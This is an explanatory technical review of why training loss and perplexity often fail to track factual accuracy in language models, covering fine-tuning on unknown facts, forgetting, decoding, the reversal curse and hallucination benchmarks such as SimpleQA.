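Developers often train a finished model further on new documents, still by predicting the next token. Loss and factual accuracy may then stop improving together. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained OLMo 7B and two Llama models this way and tested them after each epoch, or pass through the documents. Perplexity fell steadily, but factual accuracy rose early and then often fell, and it did not peak when perplexity was lowest. Repetition may be part of the reason, because a model can lower its loss on repeated documents by memorizing their wording, which does little to help it answer questions about them.

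The decline is not inevitable. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), accuracy on newly added facts rose and then leveled off, and the model learned facts related to what it already knew more easily than completely new ones. But *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* also found perplexity to be an unreliable measure of knowledge in this kind of training. It tested 12 checkpoints of Llama-2-7B as the model trained on one field after another.

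### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

Fine-tuning usually uses a much smaller set of questions and answers, and the training loss is measured only on that set. This loss can fall almost to zero while the model gets worse at everything else.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples, and recorded both the model's most likely answers and randomly sampled ones. If the model never gave the correct answer, they classified the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different kinds of facts and tested it on questions outside the training set.

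The table gives accuracy at the best point in training, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, and again after 50 epochs. The full test includes many facts the model did not know to begin with, so scores on it are low. The last two columns cover only facts that the original model always got right.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test facts: best point | 50 epochs | Well-known test facts: best point | 50 epochs |
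|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs, the model answered every training question correctly in all four runs, regardless of the training set. But the model trained on unknown facts now got 44 percent of the well-known test facts wrong, and it answered only 3.2 percent of unknown facts it had not trained on correctly.

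The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best point, it had learned most of the known facts in a mixed training set but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the set made almost no difference. They did harm only as the model learned them. Gekhman and colleagues summarize this in an equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer, each as a fraction of the training set. If half the training facts are known and half are unknown, the predicted test accuracy is 40.6 percent when the model has learned only the known half. When it has learned both halves, its training loss is lower, but the predicted accuracy is 36.4 percent.

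Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a larger effect when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93 percent while the model learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8 percent.

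The distribution of unknown facts across question types matters as well as their share. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used questions about the birth year, death year, major and university of invented people. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of these people through continued pretraining and kept the others unknown. When every training question about one attribute concerned unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had been taught about. Accuracy on real facts from Wikidata also fell.

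Dang and colleagues then replaced only 5 to 80 percent of the questions about one attribute. When the remaining questions about known people stayed in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply once most of the questions were about unknown people. When they removed those remaining questions, even a small number of unknown facts severely reduced accuracy. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the overall share of new facts, since even a few can be harmful if they are the only examples of their kind.

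### Why known facts disappear

Zucchet and colleagues found that most of the damage to their small model's existing knowledge occurred within about a hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, before the model had learned much about them. Its initial predictions about the new people were confident and wrong, so its loss on them could fall at first just because the predictions became less confident. Fine-tuning on rare people from the pretraining text did not cause this damage, and it raised recall of their attributes from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

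Researchers disagree about which part of the model is responsible for the forgetting. Dang and colleagues found that a model trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name, and the more its attention dropped, the more errors it made. Zucchet and colleagues found attention patterns almost unchanged and reproduced the forgetting in a simple network without attention. They attribute it to the feed-forward layers, which other research has linked to storing facts.

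Kaplan and colleagues tested the two parts separately by fine-tuning one and freezing the rest.

| Parts trained | New facts learned | Known training facts | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Changing the feed-forward layers is evidently enough to cause the forgetting. Dang and colleagues' result can still be correct, because changing these layers also changes the input to later attention layers, which can shift the attention patterns even when the attention weights stay fixed.

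At least three things could explain why learning new facts harms recall of old ones. The model may run out of capacity, it may learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, or the new facts may interfere with similar old ones. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts whose subjects had either natural-looking names or random identifiers. After learning that a city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of natural-looking names, but with random identifiers it stayed near zero even for a million new facts. A lack of capacity or a habit of guessing should have caused forgetting with both kinds of name, so this result is strong evidence for interference.

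The old facts may also still be stored but harder to retrieve. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained twenty facts into a model one after another. The model later failed every test question about some earlier facts, yet the sentences stating them had kept a median of 69 percent of their original gain in log-probability. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. Loss on the original sentences would have shown that the model retained most of what it had learned, even though it could not answer questions about it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) likewise describes known facts in OLMo 2 1B that collapse, recover and then erode as the model learns new ones.

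### Ways to keep the old facts

The simplest remedies are to stop training early or to leave out unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) studies fine-tuning data matched to the model's knowledge, and *PRISM* (2026) changes the training signal on the words that carry facts. Dang and colleagues add a few known facts near the end of training, which restores much of the model's attention to names and reduces errors. If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, training only the attention layers also works, as the table above shows.

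For models that do need new facts, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts and keep a frozen copy. They then train on all the facts with the loss

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

The first term is the ordinary loss on the answers. The second grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the copy. The model learned almost as many new facts as before, but accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, to 91 percent. With methods that restrict changes to the weights instead of the outputs, accuracy ended between 78 and 84 percent.

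The researchers also tried this on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Another language model judged the quality of the responses.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses preferred, epoch 4 | Known facts correct, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
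| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points compared with the original model, much less than in the experiments with a high share of unknown facts. Accuracy had been higher earlier in training, though, and ended 7.4 points below the highest in any of the runs.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift on the kind of text used in pretraining. Adding a penalty based on such text greatly reduced forgetting, even when the model had generated the text itself. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, repeating old biographies during fine-tuning helped only partly and did not prevent the initial drop. If drift also causes forgetting in larger models, developers could detect some of it by measuring average loss on general text during fine-tuning.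 Interference among a few city names would probably change that average too little to notice.

Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of lowering the loss on a fixed text. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model its own false statements. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so it also reinforces false claims in the reasoning that led to a correct answer. After training, six open models picked such claims in multiple-choice questions more often, by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for false claims about questions not used in training. The effect was just as strong for claims the model had retracted later in its reasoning. A model that picks a false claim from a list would not necessarily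 make that claim in its own answer, but the claims also became more probable as responses to the original questions.

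## From the probability of the right word to a right answer

The loss on a word depends only on the probability the model gives that word. Whether the model answers correctly also depends on the probabilities of the other words and on how the software picks a word. Many factual tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word. Chat systems often use sampling, which draws words at random according to their probabilities.

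### The most likely word

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the right answer to a question and 0.40 to one wrong answer. Further training raises the right answer to 0.30, while the wrong one stays at 0.40. The loss on the right answer falls by log 3, or 1.10 nats, which is a large improvement, but with greedy decoding the model still gives the same wrong answer.

With sampling, the model now answers correctly in 30 percent of draws instead of 10. Developers can adjust sampling with a setting called temperature, θ, which makes each word's chance proportional to p^(1/θ). A temperature below 1 favors likely words, and a temperature near 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Researchers also differ in how many answers they draw and how many must be right. The table shows how often the model passes under five rules, assuming every other wrong answer is rare.

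| Rule | Right answer at 0.10 | Right answer at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% |
| One draw | 10% | 30% |
| One draw at a temperature of 0.5 | 6% | 36% |
| At least one of ten draws is right | 65% | 97% |
| More than half of eight draws are right | under 0.1% | 6% |

The same drop in loss therefore raises the score by anything from 0 to 32 points.

An answer with a probability above one half always ranks first. If the right answer is a single word, a loss below log 2, or 0.69 nats, therefore guarantees that greedy decoding finds it. Whenever the model answers wrongly, its loss on the right answer is at least 0.69 nats, so the share of wrong answers on a whole test is at most the mean loss on the right answers divided by 0.69. A mean of 0.07 nats would guarantee about 90 percent accuracy. At a mean of 0.69 nats or more, every answer could be wrong.

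When the right answer has a probability below one half, its rank depends on how the model divides the rest of the probability among the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four options, whose right answer has a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has nearly all of it.

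They studied this with five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and the amount of computation used to train it. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, that share fell to 40 percent. Scoring only whether the model's top choice was right weakened the correlations further.

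More training usually raises the probability of the wrong options as well as the right one. The probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude at any given probability of the right answer. This is one way accuracy on a test such as MMLU can stay flat while the loss on the right answers falls.

Part of the last drop in correlation occurs because answers are scored only as right or wrong. If the smaller half of a set of evenly spaced models gets a question wrong and the larger half gets it right, the correlation is only 0.87, even though the improvement is perfectly orderly. The earlier drop is better evidence because it compares two probabilities that can both change gradually. These results are also for single questions, and average accuracy over a whole trivia test can still follow loss closely, as Du and colleagues found.

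### Mean and median loss

Accuracy can also improve while the average loss gets worse. Suppose a model answers ten questions. At first it gives each right answer a probability of 0.30 and ranks a wrong answer above it. After more training, it gives nine of the right answers a probability of 0.90 and the tenth a probability of one in a million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss on the right answers | 1.20 nats | 1.48 nats |
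| Median loss on the right answers | 1.20 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Correct with greedy decoding | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The tenth question alone now has a loss of 13.8 nats, more than all ten questions together had before. If the model gave the right answer to that question a probability of 0.01 instead, the mean loss would be 0.56 nats, less than half the original mean, but the model would still get nine out of ten right.

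Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyze a simple case in which every question has two possible answers and the model always has the same confidence in its choice. If a is its accuracy and c its confidence, the mean loss is

L = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

For a given accuracy, this loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. Three invented models show how this can reverse a ranking:

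| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 60% | 90% | 0.55 nats |
| Well calibrated | 80% | 80% | 0.50 nats |
| Overconfident | 99% | 88% | 0.56 nats |

The model with the lowest loss makes the most errors of the three. It may still be the best one for someone who needs to know how far to trust an answer.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On strings as short as those in training, loss and test score had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss usually scored higher. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst losses. The task doesn't test factual knowledge, but the result suggests that confident mistakes on unfamiliar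 inputs can make loss misleading.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme losses. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) compared the two while teaching a model facts from conversations. They used ten long conversations about software projects, generated by another model. They extracted facts from these, such as which database a project uses, and wrote about 20 short question-and-answer conversations for each fact. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these short conversations for twelve epochs and tested it after each epoch. A language model judged the answers to 1,146 questions, accepting any wording that contained the right information.

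The share of failed questions fell to its lowest point, 19.6 percent, at epoch 8. The mean loss on the test answers was lowest at epoch 3 and then roughly doubled, which developers would normally take as a sign to stop training. The median loss fell throughout, from 0.23 nats to almost zero. Across the twelve epochs, the correlation with the failure rate was 0.994 for the median and −0.506 for the mean. (The paper's abstract relates these figures to accuracy, but its results section makes clear that they concern failures.)

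The mean loss rose because a minority of tokens became extremely improbable. By the end of training, a tenth of the tokens had losses of about 11.9 nats or more, or a probability of at most about seven in a million. Many of these tokens probably came from a right answer worded differently from the model's own, so their high loss did not mean that the model's answer was wrong. In the invented example, by contrast, the extreme loss falls on a question that the model gets wrong.

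A correlation of 0.994 over twelve checkpoints does not show that the median reliably measures factual errors in general. As with Du and colleagues' checkpoints, any quantity that followed a similar curve during training would have correlated strongly. The median is also unaffected by how high the losses in the worse half are. If the model in the example got only six of the ten questions right and gave the right answer to each of the other four a probability of one in a million, the median would still be 0.11 nats. On ordinary text, where names and dates are a minority of tokens, a model could get all of them wrong and still have a very low median loss.

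### Memorized text that questions cannot retrieve

Dennis and colleagues wrote so many conversations about each fact because of an earlier finding by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of experiments on invented data. In part 3.1, they tested whether a model that has memorized a text can answer questions about it:

1. Invent 100,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth date, university and employer.
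2. Write a biography of each person with one sentence per fact. In the basic version, each person has a single biography, and the facts always come in the same order.
3. Train a GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies alone, repeating them hundreds of times.
4. Fine-tune the model on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learns how to answer.
5. Ask the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies it has read but whose questions it has not seen.

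After step 3, the model predicted the first token of each fact with over 99 percent accuracy when reading the biographies. After step 4, it could also answer nearly all of the training questions. But it correctly answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other people, and most of that average came from birth dates, which it got right 33 percent of the time. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed.

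The result changed completely when the biographies varied.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the usual order | 9.7% |
| The same sentences in one random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, all in the usual order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

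To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state at various points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had evidently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date, university and major. A question supplies only the person's name, so the model lacks the cues it relies on. The birth date is easier because it directly follows the name in every biography.

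With five varied biographies of each person, the classifier could identify all six facts with almost perfect accuracy immediately after the person's name. Any fact could come next, in any wording, so the name was the only reliable cue and the model had to connect each fact to it.

Low loss on the tokens that state a fact therefore doesn't guarantee right answers either. In the basic version, the model's loss on the employer's name was close to zero, yet it could rarely answer a question about the employer. Its loss would have been high on new sentences that give only the person's name before the fact, so testing it on such sentences would have exposed the problem.

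Mixing questions into the training text from the start also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the others, even with a single biography per person. Varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about people with only one biography each. Real training data similarly describes famous people in many wordings and obscure people in few, so the extreme failure in the basic version is unlikely to occur in a model trained on the web. Facts that appear in only one document may still be hard to retrieve.

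Lu and Zhang used similar biographies in their 4-bit experiments but had the model complete sentences instead of answering questions, so their results don't show how many questions it could have answered.

### The reversal curse

Varying the wording may not help if the name always comes before the fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always first for some facts and the description always first for others.

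| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is partly due to strict scoring, since a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Scoring does not explain the failure in reverse, because when the researchers gave the model a description it had seen only after the name, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. In the earlier example, the right answer was gaining on a wrong one, but here its probability had not risen at all. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and Llama-7B failed in the same way. The researchers also included other facts in both orders in the training data, hoping that the model would learn to reverse facts in general, but this did not help.

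The way loss works offers a plausible explanation. In "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", the model has to predict the description from the name. It never has to predict the name from the description, because the name has already appeared. The information for the reverse prediction is still available in principle. By Bayes' rule,

P(name | description) = P(name) · P(description | name) / P(description)

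One could answer a reversed question by putting each candidate name in front of the description and picking the name that makes the description most probable under the model. But when the model answers directly, it has to predict the name from the description without making this comparison, and low loss on the original sentence does not mean that it can.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent in 79 percent of cases. For the 1,573 child-parent pairs this produced, they then asked GPT-4 to name the child of each parent. It succeeded only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because the celebrities are much better known than their parents and the researchers could not check how often each order of the names appeared in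 GPT-4's training data.

The answer to a reversed question also has to follow from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two parts of a sentence is not always valid. "Canberra is a city" does not make Canberra the only right answer to "Name a city".

Several remedies change what the model has to predict during training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, answered about 80 percent of reversed questions correctly on a task where Llama scored 0. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a model on each text both forward and backward, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.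 It did far better on reversed questions than a model trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes these failures to the order of the training text. In its controlled experiments, training on both orders largely removed the failures, which did not come from misunderstanding inverse relations such as parent and child. But the remedies may not teach a model that the two directions express one fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to restore hidden words. Both worked only if the model had to predict the name or phrase that came first during training, and the model's internal states suggested that it stored the two directions as separate entries.

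### Stored and recalled facts in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for 13 recent models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model, given the original passage up to just before the fact, can either complete the passage or answer a question placed after it. They count a fact as known if the model can answer four questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed. The model passes each test if more than half of its gradable answers from eight attempts are correct.

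GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first, they could not produce between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, this fell to 11 or 12 percent. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had neither stored nor could produce fell from 85 to 23 percent. The share they had stored but could not produce without reasoning grew to as much as 40 percent.

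These definitions exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of success on each test and question, it would appear to store 99 percent of facts and know only 66 percent. Real results are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but the definitions must still account for some of the gap.

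More specific comparisons are less affected. GPT-5 answered correctly on 82.9 percent of stored facts when the questions followed the original direction and 74.0 percent when they were reversed. When the researchers offered a choice of answers, reversed questions were no harder. A model can therefore often recognize a name that it fails to produce, as one would expect from the argument based on Bayes' rule. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

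Facts from little-read Wikipedia pages showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of them, compared with 99.5 percent of facts from popular pages. But it could recall only 63.3 percent of the stored facts from little-read pages, compared with 84.6 percent of those from popular pages. For large models, a fact's rarity thus seems to affect recall more than storage, at least for facts that appear in Wikipedia.

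Rephrasing the questions made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons Calderon and colleagues ran. This is consistent with the findings of Allen-Zhu and Li, who varied the wording of the training text. Models trained on many phrasings of a fact should be able to answer newly phrased questions about it.

The storage test closely resembles ordinary pretraining, so held-out loss may be a better indicator of whether a model has stored a fact than of whether it can answer a short question about it. Calderon and colleagues did not measure loss, so their results do not show how closely it tracks either storage or question answering.

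## Factual errors when a model may decline to answer

Assistants can decline to answer, so a factual question can be answered correctly, answered incorrectly or not attempted. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A answers 40 correctly, declines 50 and gets 10 wrong. Model B can answer 60 correctly and guesses on the other 40, so it gets up to 40 wrong. B can answer more questions correctly than A but may make four times as many errors.

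Testers combine the three outcomes in several ways, which can rank the models differently. The table assumes that all of B's guesses are wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct, out of all questions) | 40% | 60% |
| Error rate (wrong, out of all questions) | 10% | 40% |
| Abstention (not attempted) | 50% | 0% |
| Correct, out of questions attempted | 80% | 60% |
| F-score (harmonic mean of accuracy and the row above) | 53 | 60 |
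| Net score (correct minus wrong) | 30 | 20 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, out of questions not answered correctly) | 17% | 100% |

If each wrong answer loses p points, A scores 40 − 10p and B scores 60 − 40p. A scores higher when p is more than two thirds.

### When guessing pays

Pretraining loss mainly reflects what a model knows. It is of little use for predicting when the model will decline to answer, because people rarely publish a text only to say that they don't know something. A base model can learn how often writers admit ignorance, but what those writers don't know is different from what the model doesn't know.

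Developers largely settle when a model guesses in later training, through the example responses they choose and the answers they reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs p points and declining earns nothing. An answer with probability q of being right is then worth q − p(1 − q) on average, so guessing pays whenever

q > p / (1 + p)

Without a penalty for wrong answers, any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, a guess is worth making only if the model is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of 9 that threshold rises to 90 percent. The next table applies these thresholds to a hypothetical model that is 95 percent sure of 40 answers, 60 percent sure of 20, 30 percent sure of 20 and 5 percent sure of 20, and is right at exactly those rates.

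| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 9 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row, but its errors range from 2 to 43.

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues blame this grading for some of the errors of finished assistants, and argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help while the main tests still reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also notes that human raters often prefer confident answers, and that models trained on their ratings learn this preference. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, makes the same argument about grading but accepts that in some other tasks, such as coding, it is useful to make attempts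 that might fail.

### Larger and tuned models avoid fewer questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) sorted the answers of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, incorrect and avoidant. They found that early models often avoided questions, while larger models with further training as assistants gave more correct answers but also more wrong answers that seemed plausible. People who checked the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions.

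The BLOOM models help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning, because each of six sizes comes in an original and a tuned version. At 7 billion parameters, the original was trained on 350 billion tokens and the tuned version on only about 4 billion more. The tuned models in the study were generally less likely to avoid answering and more likely to answer incorrectly. For the BLOOM pairs, a large difference in pretraining can't be the reason.

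Only some of the five tasks test factual recall. One covers geographical knowledge and another science, while the rest cover addition, anagrams and rearranging information. Zhou and colleagues also count text that doesn't answer the question as avoidant. An early model that produces irrelevant text therefore avoids an error, but this doesn't mean it has detected that it lacks the answer.

### SimpleQA

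OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark grades answers in three ways. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions with a single answer that does not change over time, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers matched. A language model then grades responses:

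- A correct response contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it.
- An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, even if it expresses doubt.
- A response counts as not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

The question writers kept only questions for which at least one of four OpenAI model responses was wrong, so the results overstate how often models err on ordinary questions. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty.

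| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 29.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 9.4 |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 |

Claude 3 Opus, the largest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, answered over four times as many questions correctly as Haiku, the smallest, but it also gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. Haiku made fewer errors because it declined three quarters of the questions. GPT-4o mini and the larger GPT-4o almost never declined, so GPT-4o made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly. Whether a larger model makes fewer errors therefore depends on how the developer has tuned both models to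 handle uncertainty.

Declining at the right time does not require a large model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little ability has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be correct. They also compare two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent of questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined 52 percent. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

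### GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents GPT-4.5 as an improvement from scaling up pretraining, with broader knowledge and fewer hallucinations. It contrasts the model with OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering. It reports accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA. The hallucination rate is evidently the share of all questions answered wrongly. The last column is 100 percent minus both figures.

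| Model | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answered nearly every question, so a difference in how often they declined can't explain why GPT-4.5's error rate was almost 25 points lower. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4.5 knew more. GPT-4.5's accuracy was 15.5 points higher than o1's, but its error rate was only 7 points lower, because o1 declined some of the questions it could not answer.

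Accuracy and error rate differ even more on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. The GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 was correct on 78 percent and wrong on 19 percent, compared with 55 and 20 percent for o1. GPT-4.5's accuracy was thus 23 points higher, but its error rate was only one point lower. If both rates refer to all questions, GPT-4.5 left 3 percent unanswered and o1 left 25 percent.

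We can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from lower pretraining loss. The announcement gives no loss for either model, and commercial developers seldom publish one. GPT-4.5 also differs from GPT-4o in its data, architecture and optimization, and the system card describes new supervision techniques in its later training. Any of these changes could have improved recall. It would be useful to give models with different known losses the same later training, then report all three outcomes for each.

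OpenAI's later o3 model shows that a newer model can become both more accurate and more error-prone. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports these results:

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more correct answers per 100 questions than o1, but also 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI says that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, and that the cause needs more research.

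Small differences between such tables mean little. o1's PersonQA accuracy fell from 55 to 47 percent between the two system cards, and OpenAI notes that its live models change over time. For o4-mini on SimpleQA, the o3 system card lists 20 percent correct and 79 percent wrong, while Kalai and colleagues report 24 and 75 percent.

### SimpleQA Verified and the F-score

SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a single gap in a model's knowledge can count many times. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removes such near-duplicates, balances the topics, corrects faulty answers and keeps 1,000 hard questions. Faulty or overly strict reference answers had lowered models' scores. Removing ambiguous questions and accepting a range of values for numerical answers raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4. Removing the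 easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6, still the best score in the paper's comparison.

That score is an F-score, which does not determine the error rate. With c for the share of all questions answered correctly and a for the share attempted, the formula is

F = 2c / (1 + a)

A model that attempts every question and gets 55.6 percent right and 44.4 percent wrong has an F-score of 55.6. A model that declines 30 percent of the questions gets the same F-score if it answers about 47 percent of all questions correctly and 23 percent incorrectly. The F-score also rewards some guessing, because one more attempt raises it if the chance of being right is above half the current F-score, or 28 percent here. Wei and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

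Graders can't always tell a wrong answer from a declined one. Asked how many years a television character had worked in his department, a model replied that the series never gives the exact number. The reference answer is seven, so the reply could count as a refusal or as a false claim about the series. Haas and colleagues revised the grading instructions because the automatic grader was inconsistent on such cases.

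*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applied this kind of test to more than 40 models in Chinese. Part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is a similar test that uses difficult questions on popular subjects, with answers supported by Wikipedia. These questions may be closer to everyday use than SimpleQA's, which are more obscure.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions that a language model generated from academic and industry sources, covering business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the tested model did not answer correctly, including those it declined, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's measure of the same name. If a model answers c percent of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of h, its error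 rate is h · (100 − c) percent.

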